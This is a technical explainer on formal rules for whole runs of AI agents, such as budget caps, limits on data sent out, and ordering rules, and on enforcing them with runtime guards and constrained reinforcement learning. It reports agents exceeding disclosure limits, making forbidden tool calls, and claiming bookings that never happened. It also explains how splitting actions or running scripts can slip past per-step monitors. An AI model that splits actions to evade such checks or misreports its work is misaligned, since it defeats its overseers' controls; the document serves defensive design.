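# Budgets and temporal logic as formal rules for whole runs of AI agents

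## Rules that no single step breaks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software, called the harness, carries them out. The model receives a task in plain language and a list of tools, such as a database search, an email sender or a payment service. At each step it can make a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops the run.

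Companies that give agents tools also set rules for the agents. Many rules apply to one action at a time, such as a limit on the size of a payment. Others apply to the whole run, such as a total budget, a cap on the customer data that may leave the company, or a requirement to do one thing before another. An agent can exceed a total budget even if each step looks fine on its own. Most formal languages for rules about whole sequences are older than language models. Constrained Markov decision processes are used for costs that add up over time, and temporal logic is used for the order of events.

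A run is everything an agent does on one task. The ordered record of a run is its trace, each item in the trace is an event, and the part of the trace seen so far is a prefix. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and its record a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory". The guide also separates the record from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For a rule about money, the same difference exists between a payment the agent requested and one that went through. Model outputs vary between attempts, so a run that kept every rule is weak evidence that the same agent will keep them the next time it does the task.

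### A purchasing agent with four rules

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies. Its payment tool accepts up to $2,000 per payment and rejects anything larger. The $2,000 limit is a per-step check, meaning a check that looks only at the current action and ignores what came before. The company also gives the agent four written rules:

- R1: spend at most $5,000 per run.
- R2: send at most 50 distinct customer records to outside addresses.
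- R3: pay no supplier before verifying that supplier's bank details in this run.
- R4: confirm or cancel every order before the run ends.

R1 and R2 are cumulative caps, which limit a quantity summed over a run. R3 is an ordering rule, and R4 is an obligation, something the agent must do before the run ends. In the run below, the agent places an order with supplier A and settles an old invoice from supplier B.

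| Event | What the agent does | $2,000 limit | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies supplier A's bank details | | $0 |
| 2 | Places an order with A | | $0 |
| 3 | Pays A $1,800 | passes | $1,800 |
| 4 | Verifies supplier B's bank details | | $1,800 |
| 5 | Pays B $1,900 | passes | $3,700 |
| 6 | Pays A $1,700 | passes | $5,400 |
| 7 | Confirms the order with A | | $5,400 |

Event 6, a $1,700 payment, takes the run $400 over the $5,000 cap in R1. You can't tell this from the payment alone, since the same payment would have been fine as the first of the run. Any two of the three payments fit under the cap but all three together do not, so whichever comes last takes the run over it.

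A stricter per-step limit does not help. A check without memory that allows a $1,700 payment once will allow it every time, and the third payment brings the total to $5,100. The same is true of any amount above zero. A tool that accepts one-dollar payments without recording them will accept 5,001 such payments. A prepaid card loaded with $5,000 would enforce R1, but only because its balance reflects earlier payments.

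R2 works like R1, but counts records instead of dollars. If the agent skips event 4, the payment at event 5 breaks R3, even though the tool call itself is identical. If it skips event 7, the run breaks R4 because a required event never happened, so no single event is the violation.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with two very short runs. An agent diagnosing a failed software deployment is allowed to select an unreviewed build, record a review, and route live traffic to the selected build, but live traffic must never reach an unreviewed build. In the safe run, the agent selects, reviews and routes. In the unsafe run, it skips the review. The last action is the same in both, so a check without memory must treat both runs the same way, and it either lets unreviewed code go live or blocks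 a legitimate release. Zhu and Wang's mechanism checks each change of plan, and each action, against the task that the user approved. In their tests, it let no forbidden state through in 48 cases where the plan drifted, and it completed all 48 harmless counterparts. They assembled those cases for the comparison, so the results do not measure how often agents reach such states unprompted. They credit the underlying point to earlier work on history-based access control, in which the same request can deserve different answers after different histories.

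*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the purchasing one: three purchases of $90, each under a $100 limit, together break a daily cap of $250. The paper defines a "compositional policy violation" as a run in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the governing policy. It compares this to the financial rules against structuring, where someone splits a large sum into small transactions and the offence lies in the series. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, and most of its authors work at a start-up that sells governance for agents. Its central claim, that making a step check more accurate cannot supply information the step does not contain, still holds because it follows from the definitions.

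### How often it happens

There is little evidence so far on whether agents actually break such rules. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a calendar task to an agent built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and limited how much it could disclose in total. Every action in all 60 runs was individually permitted, but the agent exceeded the total in 22 of them. When each action was screened against the task's declared purpose, the agent still exceeded the total in 20 of 60 runs, a difference well within chance. A guard that kept a running sum and refused actions past the limit prevented all violations and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. Per-step checks can miss these violations whichever model is running, but whether the violations occur depends on the model.

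*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested ordering rules in simulated customer service. It turned part of the written policy of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated retail, airline and telecom customers, into formal rules, then replayed what five Qwen models had done with no guard in place. At least 33 forbidden calls, spread over 28 runs, had changed the database, though this count includes broken rules of every kind, not only those about order. When a guard was switched on, it stopped 1,702 calls, 411 of which lacked a required earlier step. Typically the agent had tried to act before authenticating the customer or reading the record it wanted to change. The count of 411 is somewhat inflated, since 164 of those calls broke no rules other than two that the paper had made stricter than the benchmark's own. The models are also small, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, so the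 figures should not be generalized to the strongest systems.

Agents also overspend outside the laboratory. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets, mostly budgets for the cost of running the language model itself.

### Policies on paths

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give the most explicit general account of rules about whole runs. They define a run, which they call an execution path, as a finite sequence of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A step is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then produces its own path. Their motivating case is data theft, in which an agent reads a confidential database and later emails someone outside. Each step is permitted, and inspecting either one alone does not reveal the theft.

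They define a policy as a function of four things:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and whatever the organisation has registered about it. P is the path so far, s is the action the agent now proposes, and Σ is state shared between all the organisation's agents, such as a note that one of them has opened a restricted file. The value is the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. For a rule as definite as R1, the value is always 0 or 1. It is 1 if the payments in P plus the amount in s exceed $5,000, and 0 otherwise. At event 6 the total is $3,700 + $1,700 = $5,400, so the value is 1.

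The function takes the proposed action before anyone executes it, because a check run after event 6 could only report that the company had already spent $5,400. Several existing tools for limiting model costs check only after the call, and *Token Budgets* notes that each lets through one call per session that exceeds the limit.

Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same value and an auditor can later reproduce a decision from the log. Where several policies apply, they combine the values into one score for the step:

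v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The paper describes v as the probability that the step violates at least one policy. This is correct only if policy violations are independent, which they often will not be. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same suspicious attachment, v is 0.75, even though both scores reflect the same doubt. The score also rises as policies are added. Ten policies at 0.1 each give about 0.65, which could be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The paper lists this among its open problems. Neither problem arises with yes-or-no rules like R1 to R4, because v is 1 if any rule is broken and 0 otherwise.

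Writing R1 into the agent's instructions changes which paths are probable. The model becomes less likely to propose event 6, but if it does, the instruction does not stop the payment. For that reason, Kaptein and colleagues do not count a prompt as a policy function. They do count access control, the familiar system of permissions, as a very limited one. It checks whether this agent may use this type of tool and returns 0 or 1, without taking P into account. The purchasing agent may use the payment tool, so access control approves events 3, 5 and 6 alike. The $2,000 limit also takes into account the amount in the request, but not the path.

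Five of the paper's eight sample policies depend on the path P. One requires a human approval somewhere in P before a high-risk agent takes any external action. Another, which has the same form as R3, requires a check for personal data before the agent touches any. The other three depend only on the agent, so software can check them once, before the task begins. One of these requires that the agent's definition still match the one the organisation registered.

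The paper acknowledges that it contains no experiments. Its claim that access control cannot express R1 does not need any, because it follows from the definition of access control. But the paper also makes two empirical claims that it does not test, that evaluating the policies adds only modest delay and that the scores behave like real probabilities. The reference implementation belongs to Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work. It currently treats the scores as indications of severity because the data to calibrate them does not exist yet. *SARC* (2026), a competing governance framework, says the path-based view clearly explains why prompts and access control fall short, and regards its own approach as complementary.

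### A few values in place of the full history

Kaptein and colleagues say that most policies need very little of a run's history, even though a policy can be a function of the entire path and they report seeing runs of thousands of steps. Instead of reprocessing the whole run before each action, the software that checks the agent can keep a short list of values, update it after each event, and consult only the list when the next action arrives. Their examples are the highest sensitivity level of any data touched so far, whether a human has approved, and a count of steps. They call such a list a sufficient statistic, a term from mathematical statistics for a summary that loses nothing relevant to the question.

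A summary is exact for a rule when any two histories with the same summary allow the same continuations. The running total passes this test for R1. A run that has paid $1,800 and $1,900 and a run that has paid $2,000 and $1,700 both stand at $3,700, and from there both may spend another $1,300 and no more. That figure, the cap minus what the agent has used, is the remaining budget. For the four rules the values are these:

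| Rule | Value to keep | How it changes | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Total paid | Add each payment | The next payment would take it past $5,000 |
| R2 | Set of records already sent outside | Add each new record | The set would grow past 50 |
| R3 | Set of verified suppliers | Add a supplier once its details check out | The payee is missing from the set |
| R4 | Set of open orders | Add on ordering, remove on confirming or cancelling | The agent tries to finish while an order is open |

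R1 is the only rule that a checker can track with a single number. For R2, the checker has to store which records went out, because an agent that sends the same 30 records to two outside addresses has sent 60 copies but only 30 distinct records, which the rule allows. Refusing actions is not enough to enforce R4. A harness can stop the agent from declaring itself finished, but it cannot block a crash, and a run that crashes with an order open has broken the rule. The theory of safety and liveness properties covers this difference between rules that can be enforced by refusing actions and rules that require something to happen.

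Amazon's cloud service for agents already offers running totals of the R1 kind. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, a payment session can have a spending budget, and the service denies further payments in the session once the agent reaches that budget.

The written rule leaves open some decisions about how to update the list. Suppose the payment at event 3 times out and nobody knows whether the money moved. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a system for enforcing usage limits that counts each attempt against the limit before the tool runs and never reverses the count, even if the tool fails. For R1, this would guarantee that the company never overspends, but it would sometimes block a payment that the company could afford. The system also stores information other than counts. In the paper's main example, an agent may send one report to an address that it must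 first look up in a directory, so the checker stores the address that the lookup returns and discards it if a later lookup gives a conflicting answer. When a human has approved a particular message, the checker stores that approval and uses it up when the agent sends the message.

The values are only as reliable as the events they are computed from. One comparison method that Zhu and Wang tested took account of history and blocked every forbidden sequence in its model. It still allowed every operation in 11 cases, because the violations came from changed resources or outdated evidence, which lay outside the part of the trace it had access to. Kurady and colleagues raise a related problem about identity. If one customer has two account numbers in the database, the set for R2 counts that customer twice, and a supplier with two names may look unverified under one of them. R1 also applies to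 each run separately, so an agent that spends $4,000 in the morning and another $4,000 in a new run after lunch has kept R1 both times.

Agents that can write and run code pose a harder problem, because a script that loops over a list of suppliers and pays each one may appear in the trace as a single event, "ran a script", with no amounts. The total for R1 then doesn't increase when the payments are made. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest running such code in a closed environment that exposes each outside call as a separate step.

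## Limiting average cost with constrained Markov decision processes

A running total lets a checker block a payment that would exceed a cap, but it doesn't determine how an agent should act to get as much done as possible within the cap. The standard mathematical model for that problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds limits to a simpler model, the Markov decision process.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a run as a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the purchasing agent, a state could list the open orders, the verified suppliers and the payments so far. An action would be a tool call, and the reward might be 1 for each completed order. A policy is a rule that gives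 the probability of each action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, with a limit for each. A cost function assigns a number to every action in every state, such as the dollars paid. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the model from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. If rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the cost and d the limit, the problem for a run of n steps is:

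maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]
subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

The E in the second line matters most for written rules, because it puts the limit on the average total across runs, not on the total of any one run. Most published versions also multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant steps count less. A spending cap needs no discount, since a dollar spent at step 40 counts as much as one spent at step 1. Wachi and colleagues note that the key ideas carry over to the undiscounted case.

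### Two plans and one limit

Suppose an agent has only two ways of doing a task. Plan A earns a reward of 4 and costs $2,000. Plan B earns a reward of 10 and costs $8,000. The limit on average cost is $5,000.

If the policy picks B with probability p, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is $2,000 + $6,000p. The average cost reaches the $5,000 limit at p = 0.5, so the best policy within the limit picks A and B with equal probability and earns 7 on average. Half of its runs spend $8,000, but it still keeps the limit as defined above because the limit applies to the average cost. A policy that never randomises would have to choose A every time to stay within the limit, and would earn 4.

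An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so the coin toss is needed only because of the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, works through a similar case with two states. The best probability in that case also depends on how often runs begin in each state, because the limit applies to the average over starting states. A policy may therefore exceed the limit on every difficult task as long as enough easy tasks stay far enough below it. The post also raises a practical objection: a company that makes decisions about customers at random will struggle to explain or reproduce them.

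### Solving the problem as a linear programme

An exact method exists when there are few enough states to list. For each pair of a state s and an action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent is in s and takes a. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The average reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), and the average cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x, though they are generally not linear in the policy itself.

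The numbers must also describe something that an agent could actually do. The agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there, which gives one equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. The second sum covers all pairs s′ and a′. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s.

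The two-plan case has a single state, so the programme has two unknowns. It maximises 4x(A) + 10x(B) subject to x(A) + x(B) = 1 and 2,000x(A) + 8,000x(B) ≤ 5,000, and the solution is x(A) = x(B) = 1/2. A theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, with M limits, some best policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single spending limit, some best policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

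This method needs a list of all states and all transition probabilities, and nobody has either for a language model agent. If the state is the text the model has read, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible states after 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Training methods use sampled runs instead.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ, also known as the Lagrange multiplier. Training gives the agent a reward of rₜ − λcₜ at each step, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP that standard reinforcement learning can handle. After each round, the trainer compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

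new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the price moves. The price rises while the agent spends more than the limit, falls while the agent spends less, and never drops below zero. In the two-plan case, suppose the price starts at 0 and moves by 0.0001 for every $1,000 of spending above or below the limit.

| Round | Price per dollar | Value of A after pricing | Value of B after pricing | Plan chosen | Spending |
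|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | B | $3,000 over |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 3.4 | 7.6 | B | $3,000 over |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 5.2 | B | $3,000 over |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 2.2 | 2.8 | B | $3,000 over |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 1.6 | 0.4 | A | $3,000 under |
| 6 | 0.0009 | 2.2 | 2.8 | B | $3,000 over |

From round 4 on, the price alternates between 0.0009 and 0.0012, and the agent between B and A. Across rounds the agent spends $5,000 and earns 7 on average, which is the right answer. But the policy from any single round either overspends on every run or earns only 4. Smaller steps would bring the price closer to 0.001, though the agent would keep switching.

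Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty is general, and that a trainer cannot stop at some round and keep that round's policy. Averaging the policies from all rounds recovers the best one, but with neural networks this would mean storing every version of the network. They proposed giving the policy the current penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) as an input and continuing to update that weight after training, so that the agent switches behaviour as it runs. In a simulation of an agent that had to divide its time between four regions, all 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. The guarantee concerns the long-run average within one very long run, so it offers little to a purchasing agent that finishes in seven events.

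### When the price gives the right answer

The right price for cost is the reward gained from each extra dollar in the budget, which here is 0.001. Raising the limit from $5,000 to $6,000 would let the agent choose B in two thirds of runs and increase its average reward from 7 to 8.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a right price exists under fairly mild conditions. For any price λ, consider the highest value that any policy can reach of

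E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

This value is never lower than the best reward within the limit, because the second term never lowers the value of a policy that stays within the limit. The dual problem is to find the smallest such value over all prices, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best reward within the limit. In the two-plan case, the value is 10 at a price of 0, 8.5 at 0.0005, 7 at 0.001, and 10 again at 0.002. The minimum is 7, which is also the reward of the best mix, so the gap is zero.

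The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly under every limit (Slater's condition). Plan A does so here, with $3,000 to spare. The theorem also covers the full range of randomised policies. Without randomisation, the best allowed reward would be 4 while the dual value stayed at 7, a gap of 3. The proof uses randomisation to show that for any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. The best achievable reward therefore rises with the limit along a curve that never bends upwards, so it has a suitable price at every point. Paternain and colleagues treat discounted totals. For undiscounted total cost, Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* had already shown that a pair of linear programmes has no gap under suitable conditions.

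The result is weaker for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy, but they acknowledge that the networks people use often cannot. Their method also assumes that each round of training finds a nearly optimal policy for the current penalty weight. The zero gap depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is above zero when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to allow for the worst of them.

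### Why a fixed penalty is not a limit

No fixed penalty per dollar singles out the half-and-half policy in the two-plan case. With a penalty of 0.0008, the agent chooses B every time and spends $8,000. With a penalty of 0.0012, it chooses A every time and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 0.001, both plans and every mixture of them score the same, so an agent that always overspends scores as well as one that tosses a coin. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that fixed penalties have the same problem for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places.

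A penalty that keeps average spending within budget can also stop doing so when the task changes. Suppose the penalty is 0.0012 per dollar and plan B's reward rises from 10 to 12. After the penalty, B is worth 2.4 and A is still worth 1.6, so the agent switches to B and its average spending increases from $2,000 to $8,000, even though the budget is the same. The penalty sets only how much reward the agent must gain for each extra dollar, so its total spending still depends on the rewards available.

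Researchers sometimes start with a limit but end up with a fixed penalty. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training language models to shorten their written reasoning, derives a Lagrangian for a limit on length, then treats the multiplier as a constant chosen in advance. This rewards shorter reasoning but does not enforce any particular length.

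### Four readings of "at most $5,000"

The instruction "spend at most $5,000" could mean any of four things, each with a different formal constraint. The table applies the four constraints to the two plans, using 5% wherever a constraint needs a threshold.

| Reading | Requirement | Most runs that may use plan B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Mean spending is at most $5,000 | 50% | 7 |
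| With high probability | At least 95% of runs spend at most $5,000 | 5% | 4.3 |
| In the worst tail | The most expensive 5% of runs average at most $5,000 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| In every run | No run spends more than $5,000 | 0% | 4 |

The second reading is a chance constraint, which limits how often runs go over budget but not by how much. A policy that spends $2,000 in 95% of runs and a million dollars in the rest would satisfy it. The third uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, so it accounts for the size of the overspending. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops Lagrangian training methods for both.

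A limit on average cost only weakly constrains individual runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but the 10 costly episodes each reach four times that limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that average and probabilistic constraints are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost can make the first imply the second. For R1, a suitable cost is 1 at the step where the running total first passes $5,000 and 0 at every other step, which requires the state to include the remaining budget. The average cost is then the share of runs that break the cap, so limiting it to 0.05 gives the second reading and limiting it to 0 gives the fourth. No policy can have an average cost below 0, so Slater's condition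 fails when the limit is 0 and the 2019 theorem no longer applies.

A written rule such as R1 usually means the fourth reading. "At most $5,000 per run" applies to each run, so a $2,000 run does not make up for an $8,000 one. The average reading suits budgets that many runs share, where the company cares mainly about the overall bill. Even then, the limit holds only in expectation. If 100 runs share $500,000 and each one tosses the coin, the total exceeds $500,000 about 46% of the time.

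The stricter readings usually reduce reward, as the last column of the table shows and as Wachi and colleagues observe of the field in general. Ordinary Lagrangian training aims only to meet the average limit, which guarantees the least about single runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports that with neural networks the method does not guarantee even the average limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may break its limits while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting, and that the method is not a hard safety filter. Constrained policy optimisation, a rival method, builds an estimate of the cost limit into each update. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that Lagrangian methods kept to cost limits more consistently than this rival in one set of simulated tests, and that neither method guarantees safety in a single run.

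### Language models trained under a cost limit

The best-known use of these methods on language models limits harmful answers, not spending. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness under a threshold. It alternates between updating the language model and updating the weight on the harmfulness penalty, which it raises or lowers based on a moving average of recent cost scores.

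Formally this is a CMDP in which each step adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the answer. The cost is zero until the last token, when the cost model scores the whole answer, so costs don't accumulate over steps. This training teaches the model to avoid harmful answers on average, but gives it no practice at keeping a total cost under a cap across many tool calls.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly still measures cost for each answer separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the expected harm over a batch of prompts and raises the penalty on harm when the estimate exceeds the threshold. Other methods change the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors, HC-RLHF, which replaces the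 average limit with a guarantee at a chosen confidence level, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the Lagrange multiplier behaved as the theory predicts, rising while the model's harm score was above the threshold and falling once the score dropped below it. Loosening the threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers chose 1.495 because it balanced the two well. That number is a score from a learned cost model and has no meaning outside it. A written rule such as a $5,000 cap is set outside the training process, and its author would not change it to improve the agent's performance.

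A smaller group of papers does sum costs over steps. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) trains a controller to choose which of several language models works on a problem at each step, with a limit on the use of each model. It applies a penalty every time the controller picks a given model. The developer tunes the penalties, and the paper acknowledges that the result is not strictly equivalent to the original limits.

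The closest match to the textbook method comes from robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which brought CMDP training to these models. *SafeDojo* (2026) generates possible movement sequences in a learned simulator, estimates a reward and a safety cost for each, and increases the penalty on cost when the average cost passes the limit. It avoids fixed penalties because a high enough reward can outweigh them even when a sequence exceeds the cost budget.

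Some work on language models does not limit average cost. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) limits how often an agent's set of candidate answers misses the correct one, and recomputes the weight on that limit at each update. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) trains models to keep their reasoning within a token budget on each attempt, which it treats as a stricter problem than a CMDP.

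None of these papers trains an agent to keep its payments, or the records it sends out, under a cap. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest formulation. It adds up the cost of every tool call in a run and sets the reward to zero if the total exceeds the budget. Plan B would then earn 0 and the agent would choose A. But zero reward is only an incentive to stay within budget, and an agent that is going to fail the task anyway loses nothing more by overspending. The paper also calls direct training on this objective impractical, because there are too many possible tool arguments to explore and the available tools keep changing.

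## Limits that must hold in every run

To follow R1, an agent has to account for its earlier payments when choosing each new one. State augmentation builds this into a decision process by adding the remaining budget to the state. One open order with $5,000 left is then a different state from the same order with $1,300 left, and the best action may differ between them. The limit becomes part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a good policy without a separate constraint.

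### Carrying the remaining budget along

Let d be the cap, cₜ the cost of the action at step t, and bₜ the remaining budget just before that action. Then:

b₁ = d
bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

An action that would make the budget negative is either unavailable or heavily penalized. R1's budget starts at $5,000. The payments at events 3 and 5 reduce it to $3,200 and then $1,300. The $1,700 payment at event 6 would leave −$400, so the agent cannot make it. It can still pay up to $1,300, ask a person to raise the cap, or stop.

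If costs are never negative, checking the budget after every step is no stricter than checking the total at the end, because a total that has passed the cap cannot come back down. Refunds can make the two checks disagree. If the agent pays out $5,400 and a supplier then returns $400, the final total is within the $5,000 cap, but the run exceeded the cap before the refund. R1 leaves open whether that counts as a violation. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the stricter version, in which the total must stay within the budget at every step with probability 1. One of their examples is a car that can refuel on the way but cannot run on fuel it will buy later.

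Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trace the idea back to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski. Chow and colleagues had already added a running quantity to the state for limits on the worst tail of outcomes, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had added the penalty weight. Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget itself, which is easier to interpret, and changed the objective so that every step with a negative budget incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy whose expected penalty is finite must then stay within the cap with probability 1. They implemented this as a wrapper around the simulated environment, so a developer can combine it with almost any training algorithm.

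A computer cannot train with infinite penalties, so the wrapper uses a large finite one. The best achievable score approaches the infinite-penalty score as the penalty grows, but a trained network only approximates the best policy. On a simulated pendulum, every test run of three augmented algorithms stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and constrained policy optimisation had runs that went over. In a harder test, where simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, a few runs of the augmented policy also went over.

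Sootla and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like one with no limit. Without the remaining budget in its state, an agent balancing a double pendulum became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On the simpler pendulum, leaving out the budget did little harm, because every run started from nearly the same position and used up the budget at nearly the same rate. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, probably because such large values caused numerical problems in training.

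### Finding the best plan under a hard cap

McMahan and Zhu forbid, rather than penalise, any action that could cost more than the remaining budget. Their algorithm starts from the first state with nothing spent, works forward through the allowed actions, and lists every pair of state and running total that the agent could reach. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP, whose solution is the best policy under the cap. If all amounts are in whole dollars and there are no refunds, R1 allows 5,001 different totals, so the new MDP has at most 5,001 times as many states as the original.

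McMahan and Zhu prove that, under a hard cap, any randomised policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that never spends more and earns at least as much. But a policy that doesn't track its running total can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. It must either be cautious in case it has already spent a lot, or assume it has not and risk exceeding the cap.

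Computing the best policy can still be difficult. Choosing which invoices to pay with $5,000 is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is easier when costs are in whole dollars than in fractions of a cent. When costs vary too finely, McMahan and Zhu's approximate method still matches the best reward, but lets the total exceed the cap by a small margin that the developer chooses. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that keeps all of them is NP-hard in general. The purchasing agent can at least keep both R1 and R2 by paying nobody and sending nothing.

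### What a hard cap costs

An agent can earn less under a hard cap than under an average limit of the same size. With the two plans, the best reward fell from 7 to 4. With a hard cap of $8,000, the agent can always choose plan B and earn 10. With a cap of $7,999, it can only choose plan A and earn 4, while an average limit of $7,999 would still allow an average reward of about 9.999. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best reward can drop this sharply after the slightest change in a cost or a budget. They also show that lowering an average limit until every run fits under the real cap can give up an arbitrary amount of reward.

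The loss in experiments is often smaller. Sootla and colleagues found that most runs of their method in the robot test scored about as well as those of a Lagrangian method. A few runs, in which the policy seemed to put safety ahead of reaching the goal, lowered their method's average score. On the double pendulum, their method gave the best overall results.

A hard cap also requires the agent to know what an action could cost before taking it. This is easy for a payment tool because the amount is in the tool call. But suppose the purchasing agent has $1,300 left and a courier charges between $900 and $1,500, depending on the parcel's weight at collection. The agent then can't use the courier, even if most parcels cost $900. If the price has no upper bound, the agent can never use the courier under a hard cap. One solution is a tool that lets the agent set a maximum price and cancels the order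 if the price turns out higher. An agent trained with penalties doesn't need to know costs in advance because it learns them from experience, but it goes over budget many times while learning. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training.

A run can also reach a dead end, where the money runs out with the task half done. Suppose the $1,800 and $1,700 payments to supplier A are two instalments on the same order. Paying supplier B's $1,900 invoice at event 5 keeps the agent well within the cap but leaves too little for A's second instalment, so the agent has spent $1,800 on an order it cannot complete. A check that tests only whether the current payment fits the remaining budget would approve events 3 and 5 and refuse event 6. An agent that looked ahead would have seen at the start that A's order and B's invoice cost $5,400 together, and that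 it had to choose between them.

In some dead ends, the agent cannot even keep its rules. If supplier A charges $1,500 to cancel the order and the agent has $1,300 left, it can neither pay for the order nor cancel it without breaking R1, and leaving the order open breaks R4. McMahan and Zhu note that checking only the current cost can lead to such states, because it ignores the future. This cannot happen if a free action is always available. That is true for R1 on its own, since the agent can always stop paying, but it may not be true once the agent also has to meet obligations that cost money.

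### Agents told about their budget

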